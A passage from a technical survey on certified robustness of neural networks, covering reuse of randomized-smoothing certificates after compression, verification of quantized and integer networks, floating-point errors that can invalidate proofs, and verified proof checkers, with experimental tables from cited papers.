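Exact solvers work only on small networks. Randomized smoothing can handle much larger ones because it needs only the classifier's predictions. To classify an image x, it makes many copies of x, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, runs the classifier f on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent prediction. The guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier, not to f itself.

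Let p be a proven lower bound on the probability that f gives class c on a noisy copy of x. If p is greater than 1/2, the smoothed classifier returns c for every changed image within the radius

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

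The formula holds because a small change to x moves the centre of the noise only a little, so the noisy copies before and after the change largely overlap. For a change of length r, the probability of class c cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), a bound that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) also uses. The bound stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

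The exact probability is impractical to compute, so the verifier estimates it from samples. It uses a first batch to choose the class and a larger one to calculate p, allowing a small chance α that the bound is wrong. Each sample requires running the network once. Modern implementations may use about 2,000 samples per image, and others use tens of thousands.

### Correcting the radius after compression

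*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) presents IRS, a method that reuses these samples for a modified network f′. IRS computes an upper bound ζ on how often f′ and the original network disagree on noisy copies of the same image.

If f′ fails to return class c, either f also failed to return it or the two networks disagreed. The probability of at least one of two events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so f′ returns c with probability at least p − ζ. If p − ζ is still greater than 1/2, the smoothed version of f′ has the certified radius

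R′ = σ·Φ⁻¹(p − ζ).

For each image, IRS stores the predicted class, the bound p, the random seeds that generated the noise, and the original network's outputs.

1. Recreate part of the old noise from the seeds and run only the modified network on these noisy copies.
2. Count how often its answers differ from the stored ones, and calculate ζ from this count, with its own permitted chance of error.
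3. Subtract ζ from p and calculate the new radius. If p − ζ is at most 1/2, give no certificate.

With fresh noise, the verifier would have to run both networks, which would take twice as long. The largest benchmark needed less than 2 MB of storage. Using the same samples to estimate p and ζ is sound because the proof adds the two chances of error, which doesn't require the estimates to be independent. In the experiments, each chance of error was 0.1%, so the new certificate held with at least 99.8% confidence.

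The saving arises because small probabilities need fewer samples to estimate within a given margin of error. Reaching an error of 0.5 percentage points at 99% confidence takes 216,900 samples if the true probability is 50%, but 41,500 if it is 5%. Two similar networks rarely disagree, so ζ is usually near zero, while p can be anywhere between 1/2 and 1.

Suppose the original network returned the correct class on 80,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an image, with σ = 1. The table compares ways of certifying a modified network with 1,000 samples. For the fresh run, we assume the modified network returns that class on 800 of them.

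| Certificate | Bound ζ | Bound on class probability | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, 100,000 samples | – | 0.796 | 0.83 |
| Modified network, fresh run | – | 0.761 | 0.71 |
| Modified network, reuse with 2 disagreements | 0.011 | 0.785 | 0.79 |
| Modified network, reuse with 60 disagreements | 0.087 | 0.709 | 0.55 |

For the same number of network runs, reuse gives a larger radius than a fresh run when there are two disagreements, but a smaller one when there are 60. IRS subtracts every disagreement, even one where the modified network corrected a mistake or replaced one wrong class with another. A fresh run counts only how often the answer is c, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

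IRS also switches to a fresh run when p is very high, above 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on ImageNet, a large photo dataset. A p this high is easy to estimate, and near 1 even a small subtraction from p shortens the radius noticeably. With σ = 1, lowering p from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces the radius from 2.33 to 2.05.

### Savings on larger networks

Ugare and colleagues tested three ResNet classifiers trained on noisy images, two for CIFAR-10 with 20 and 110 layers and one for ImageNet with 50 layers. They measured how long it took to reach a given average certified radius over 500 images, counting the radius as zero if the answer was wrong or the certificate was missing. The times exclude certification of the original network.

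The main experiment used 100,000 samples per image for the original network and 5,000 to 50,000 for its int8 version, with σ = 1. On the 110-layer network, reuse cut the time from 2.91 to 0.71 hours, a 4.1x speedup. On ImageNet, reuse cut the time for an average radius of 0.90 from 53.93 to 40.58 hours, a 1.33x speedup.

A broader set of experiments used 10,000 samples for the original network and 100 to 1,000 for each modified one. These are the average speedups. The last column gives the average ζ after 20% pruning, measured with 1,000 samples.

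| Network | σ | int8 | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | ζ at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.63 | 1.39 | 1.13 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 2.65 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.39 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 1.23 | 0.03 |
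| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 2.60 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.01 | 0.07 |

The paper's text gives 0.99 as the lowest speedup for pruned networks, but two ImageNet results in its table are 0.87, so reuse was slower than starting from scratch in those cases. For int8 quantization, the average ζ was between 0.006 and 0.01 on all networks. Light pruning did about as well as int8, so the size of the change matters more than its type.

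Reuse helps most when the noise is strong, because p is then further from 1 and harder to estimate from scratch. But strong noise also makes the classifier less accurate. The smoothed ResNet-110 classified 76.6% of the images correctly at σ = 0.25 and only 55.6% at σ = 1, where the speedups were highest.

An average radius could hide losses on individual images. For ResNet-110 with int8 weights and σ = 1, an earlier version of *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports that reuse gave a smaller radius than a fresh run for only 6% of the images, the same radius for 52% and a larger one for 41%.

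The advantage of reuse also depends on how many samples the fresh run uses. The reused radius cannot exceed the original one, whereas a fresh run with enough samples approaches the true radius of the modified network. On ResNet-20, the fresh run overtook IRS once it used about 75% as many samples as the original certificate.

Other methods reduce the computation needed for smoothing without using an old certificate, and the reported speedups do not account for them. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes a test for deciding during sampling when there are enough samples, whereas the IRS baseline uses a fixed number. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with a calculation and report reducing computation by nearly an order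 of magnitude. If new certificates become that much faster to compute, reusing old ones will save less time.

### How the guarantees differ from those of templates

A developer can reuse a template for hundreds of queries about an image, but the cores in MUC-G4 apply to only one query and a smoothing certificate applies to only one image. The table compares what a developer has to keep and check.

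| | Template | Unsatisfiable cores | Smoothing certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | a box at one layer | sets of neuron states | class, bound p, noise seeds and old answers |
| Checked on the modified network | the proof from the box to the output, and containment of each query | each core, with further search where one fails | disagreements on the old noise |
| Guarantee | every input in the region | every input in the region | every change within the radius, for the smoothed classifier, with a stated confidence |
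| Largest network in the reuse experiments | 8,960 neurons | 300 hidden neurons | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |

If p and ζ are valid bounds, the smoothing guarantee covers every change within the radius, whereas SimCert's probabilistic guarantee allows exceptions within the input region. The smoothing guarantee is also probabilistic, because the bounds may be wrong if the noise samples were unrepresentative. With a permitted error of 0.2% per image, up to one false certificate could be expected among 500 images.

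Reuse makes some of these errors occur together. If the original bound p is wrong for an image, the error carries over to every modified network certified from it. Separate runs would draw new samples for each network. Certifying ten versions from the same stored bound therefore doesn't give a developer ten independent confirmations.

A certificate for a smoothed classifier also doesn't apply to a single run of the compressed network. The device has to classify many noisy copies of each input and take the most frequent answer, which uses up some of the time that compression saves. The radius also may not cover the attacks that templates were designed for. A 2 × 2 patch that turns four black pixels white on an MNIST image changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 2, well beyond the radius of 0.83 in the example.

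Zargarbashi and colleagues weaken the guarantee further to reduce computation. They replace the full certificate with a quicker test, calibrated so that at most a chosen share of future images wrongly pass on average. On ImageNet, with a 5% limit, a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the test needed 51 network runs per image instead of 2,000, and 56% of the images passed, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. The 5% limit applies to the whole stream of images, so it doesn't guarantee that the result for any particular image is correct.

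## Does the certificate cover the network that runs on the device?

A certificate is a statement about one mathematical function. A device may compute a slightly different function, because it rounds numbers that the verifier treated as exact. Researchers use "quantized network" for three different things, and a proof about one of them need not hold for the others:

- The rounded-weight network has weights on a coarse grid but computes with them in floating-point arithmetic. FANC verifies networks of this kind.
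- The integer network also stores each neuron's value as a small integer, so every layer rounds and clips its results.
- The deployed program is the code on a particular processor, with its own number formats and order of operations.

*How many bits does it take to quantize your neural network?* gives an exact rule for the integer network. The zero point is 0 and the scale is 2^−F, where F is the number of fractional bits. To compute a neuron, the device

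1. multiplies the stored inputs by the stored weights and adds the products,
2. divides the sum by 2^F and drops the fraction,
3. adds the stored bias, and
4. clips the result to the range from zero to a fixed cap.

In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) add the bias before dividing, which can change the result. If the sum is 1.5 grid steps and the bias is 0.5, adding the bias first gives 2. Dropping the fraction first gives 1, and the device then has to store the bias as either 0 or 1. A developer therefore needs to know which rule a certificate assumes.

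### A rounded value that leaves the template

In the example network, the template is h1 in [0.5, 1.1] and h2 in [0, 0.45], and the verifier proves from it that d = h1 − h2 is at least 0.05. A new query with x1 in [0.45, 0.5] and x2 in [0.1, 0.12] gives h1 in [0.55, 0.62] and h2 in [0.33, 0.40], which lies inside the template. All the weights are 1 or −1, so rounding them to a grid leaves them unchanged, and the old proof covers the rounded-weight network.

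Now suppose the device rounds h1 and h2 to the nearest multiple of 0.25 but keeps the inputs exact. At the input (0.5, 0.1), h1 drops from 0.6 to 0.5 and h2 rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The rounded h2 is outside the template, and d is 0, so the two classes tie and the property fails. The containment check missed this because it used the values before rounding.

The verifier can fix this by including the rounding error in its rule for each layer. On a grid with step s, that error is at most s/2. With zonotopes, the verifier gives each neuron a new noise symbol with coefficient s/2. With boxes, it widens each interval by s/2 at both ends. It can instead round the end points, which gives tighter bounds and is sound because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. The verifier can handle clipping with its existing rules, since a ReLU with a cap is equivalent to two ordinary ReLUs in sequence.

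The table shows the same query at five precisions.

| Fractional bits | Step | h1 after rounding | h2 after rounding | Smallest d | Inside the template, end points rounded | Inside the template, widened by s/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no | no |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 | no | no |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 | yes | no |
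| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.3125 to 0.375 | 0.1875 | yes | yes |

With two fractional bits, the widened state has h2 in [0.205, 0.525], which does not fit in the template, so the transfer correctly fails. With four bits, the widened state fits, and the old proof also covers the integer network. Each layer in the suffix rounds again, and the template is valid only if the property still holds despite those errors. In this example, the last layer subtracts one grid value from another, so it adds no error.

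The direction of rounding also matters. If the device truncates to a multiple of 0.25 instead of rounding to the nearest one, every h1 in this query becomes 0.5 and every h2 becomes 0.25, and the property holds. The truncation error on a non-negative value lies between −s and 0, so the verifier has to shift each interval down by s/2 before widening it.

### Exact verification of integer networks

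In the table, the network is robust with no fractional bits, not robust with one or two, and robust again with three or four. This non-monotonic behaviour, mentioned in the first section, arises because extra bits do not always move a rounded value in the same direction. For instance, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three.

*How many bits does it take to quantize your neural network?* constructs a network with one input and four hidden neurons. Around one input value, the version with two fractional bits is vulnerable, while the versions with one and three are robust. Around another input value, the two-bit version is robust and the other two are vulnerable. With three fractional bits, no value in the network needs rounding, so the real-valued network also differs from the two-bit version around both input values.

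The paper's remedy is to verify the integer network exactly. Its method translates the four steps for every neuron into a formula about strings of bits and adds the condition that the output violates the property. An SMT solver, a program that decides such formulas, then either finds a violating input or proves that none exists. The solving time depended heavily on the order in which the formula added up a neuron's weighted inputs. On an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons, the solver timed out on every query above 6 bits when the formula added them one after another. When the formula added them in pairs, then added those sums in pairs, and so on, the solver found every attack within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes.

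The experiments also compared these exact answers with those of Reluplex, which verifies the real-valued network. Some of Reluplex's conclusions were false for the integer versions, and these errors became more frequent as the number of bits fell. Acceptable robustness also required more bits than test accuracy alone would suggest.

Henzinger and colleagues make the formulas smaller. They compute an interval for each neuron under the integer rule. If the interval shows that a neuron can never reach zero or its cap, they remove that case from the formula. They also use the intervals to give each variable only the bits it needs. Finally, they reuse multiplications, for example by computing 6x as a shifted copy of 3x. They tested this on a 6-bit MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The table gives the share of queries solved, with the same underlying solver in both columns.

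| Attack radius | Earlier encoding | Smaller encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

Most of the gain came from removing impossible cases. Without that step, the solver finished 22.5% of the queries instead of 81.3%. Exact integer verification thus relies on the same kind of interval bounds as a proof by enclosure. However, this network is far smaller than those in the template experiments.

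Later work has kept the exact approach. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) applies software verification techniques to fixed-point networks. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) encodes quantized networks as bit-vector formulas with variables wide enough to prevent overflow. Negative numbers slowed its solver considerably, so it rearranges each sum to multiply only non-negative numbers and subtract once at the end.

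Whether integer networks are fundamentally harder to verify than real-valued ones depends on how one states the problem. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying integer networks is PSPACE-hard, and most researchers believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying real-valued ReLU networks. Their proof allows properties that manipulate individual bits, and it uses neurons whose bit width grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that verification remains NP-complete at a fixed precision, even for bit-level properties. They attribute the earlier result to the richer language for properties, although their own result suggests that the unbounded bit width matters too. For an 8-bit network and an ordinary robustness property,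 the worst case is therefore in the same complexity class as for a real-valued ReLU network, although the many steps in each neuron's output still make verification harder in practice.

### Choosing the precision to fit the proof

Developers can also first decide how much error the proof can tolerate, then generate integer code that stays within that limit. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks that control machines. Verifiers of such controllers usually assume real arithmetic but can allow for a stated error in the network's output. The paper's tool, Aster, takes the network, the range of each input and the allowed error, and produces fixed-point code in two stages.

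1. It uses interval arithmetic to find the largest value each variable can take, and reserves enough bits before the point to rule out overflow.
2. It uses mixed-integer programming to choose the cheapest number of bits after the point that keeps the total error within the limit. Different variables may get different numbers of bits.

Aster took 50 seconds on a 500-neuron controller for a unicycle model, with the permitted error set to 0.001, while Daisy, an older general-purpose tool, took 2 hours and 46 minutes. Aster's code ran in 27 clock cycles, compared with 178 for Daisy's. Aster also handled networks on which Daisy ran out of time. The largest had 44,545 parameters and took Aster 3 hours and 49 minutes.

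If the same error limit held for each of a classifier's scores, a certificate with a proven margin above 0.002 would also hold for the integer code. But Lohar and colleagues tested controllers with numerical outputs, so it is unclear how few bits a classifier would need. The guarantee also applies only to inputs within the declared ranges, since an input outside them could cause an overflow.

### How floating-point arithmetic can defeat a proof

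Even without integer rounding, the deployed program differs from the function in the proof. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant bits, so almost every operation rounds its result. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether these rounding errors can make a certificate false. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 32 provably robust images from each dataset, they adjusted the brightness until the proof only just succeeded. They then ran the networks with five standard implementations of convolution and searched for misclassified images inside the certified region.

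They found an image that violates the certificate in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution, a fast method that had the largest rounding errors of the implementations, accounted for 32 of these cases. Because each implementation rounds differently, an image that violates the certificate on one may not violate it on another.

These failures occurred where the proven margin was almost zero. The incomplete verifier CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the adjusted ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove robustness with so small a margin. Loose bounds can therefore give some accidental protection on ordinary networks. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network's weights themselves, they could make CROWN certify a false property too. They point out that this matters when a developer uses a verifier to decide whether to accept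 a network from an untrusted source.

*No Soundness in the Real World* examines a further problem, which is that the order of additions can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A processor that adds in parallel may use a different order on each run. The paper therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-valued function, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed program can produce.

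To test existing verifiers, the paper added neurons to an MNIST network that change its answers depending on the number format or the order of additions. One such network classified 0.11% of test images correctly when a GPU processed them one at a time, and 98.11% when it processed ten at once. All eight verifiers, including DeepZ, missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the test networks. None was practically sound, although DeepZ and several others account for rounding in their own arithmetic.

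These results show that a template can pass both soundness checks while the deployed program behaves differently, and that a large proven margin does not protect against malicious weights. But the networks were built to deceive, so the results are not evidence that ordinary compressed networks often violate their certificates.

### Ways to close the gap

The usual defence is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This protects the proof from rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that it also covers the deployed program if the device always adds in the same order and the verifier uses that order, with the same precision and rounding. If the order is unknown or varies, this guarantee no longer holds. The paper conjectures that finding the worst order is NP-hard, and shows that simple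 rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find it.

A coarser bound avoids the search for the worst order. According to a textbook result in numerical analysis, adding n products in any order causes an error of at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. For a neuron with 784 inputs whose products have absolute values adding up to 50, this is about 0.002. A verifier could add this error bound to each neuron's interval, like the rounding term for integers. In a network that hides numbers as large as 2⁵³, the term would be so large that the proof would fail. But the bound applies only if the program computes this sum, and Winograd convolution computes a different one.

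Jia and Rinard reject the simplest alternative, which is to verify a slightly larger region than needed or demand a small extra margin, because nobody knows how much extra is enough without a sound bound on the numerical error. Solvers that calculate with exact fractions remove the verifier's numerical errors, but their results hold only for a program that also calculates exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest that developers of sound verifiers at least state which implementations their results cover.

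They also propose quantization as a solution. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as nothing overflows. Henzinger and colleagues give 2k + log₂ n + 1 as a safe number of bits for the sum of n products of k-bit numbers. For 8-bit values and 784 inputs, this is about 27 bits, so an ordinary 32-bit register is enough. Moving to integers invalidates a proof about real numbers but makes it much easier to write a new one that matches the hardware. The verifier still needs the right rounding rule, caps and scales.

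### Who checks the reused proof?

So far we have assumed that the verifier works correctly. Verifiers are complicated programs, and several have given wrong answers in the field's annual competitions. Proof reuse adds more code that can go wrong. For example, a containment test could have a bug, or a cache could return a template for the wrong network.

*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, by Yang, Tan and colleagues, presents a three-stage pipeline that removes the need to trust the solver. In a binarized network, every neuron outputs 0 or 1 and every weight is −1 or 1, so a query is a purely logical problem without rounding.

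1. A solver searches for an input that violates the property. If there is none, it writes down the steps of its proof.
2. A second program adds details that make the steps easier to check.
3. A small checker goes through every step and accepts or rejects the proof.

Only the checker has to be correct, and the researchers proved that it is, down to its machine code. If either of the other programs makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof.

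The evaluation ran the pipeline on 960 robustness queries. The qualitative task was to prove that no adversarial input exists, which was true for 125 of the queries. The quantitative task was to estimate the number of adversarial inputs to within a factor of 1.8, with at least 80% probability.

| Task | Fully checked results | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | 124 of 125 (99%) | 77 of 125 (62%) |
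| Quantitative | 827 of 960 (86%) | 41 of 960 (4%) |

The qualitative figure leaves out queries that do have an adversarial input, since running the network on that input confirms the answer. Checking can take longer than solving. One rival solver finished 123 of the 125 queries, but its checker confirmed only 67 of the proofs within the time limit. The pipeline also exposed an error in Yang and colleagues' own solver, which had applied some of the network's constraints incorrectly. This error would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

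They note that no fully verified proof checker exists yet for conventional neural network verifiers, and their experiments do not involve reused proofs. Still, a similar division of labour would suit proof transfer. For a template, a checker would need the modified network's weights, the template and the query, and would repeat the validity and containment checks with outward rounding. Repeating these checks takes about as long as running them the first time, so the checker would save time only by skipping the search and the failed attempts.

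The cores from MUC-G4 suit existing checkers better. Checking that every combination of neuron states contains a core is a purely logical problem, which checkers for SAT solvers can handle. For each core, the LP solver can supply multipliers that combine the constraints into an obvious contradiction, and checking this requires only multiplying and adding exact fractions.

In all these cases, the checker confirms a statement about a formula or a list of weights. The developer still has to make sure that the formula correctly represents the network and that the device loads the same weights.
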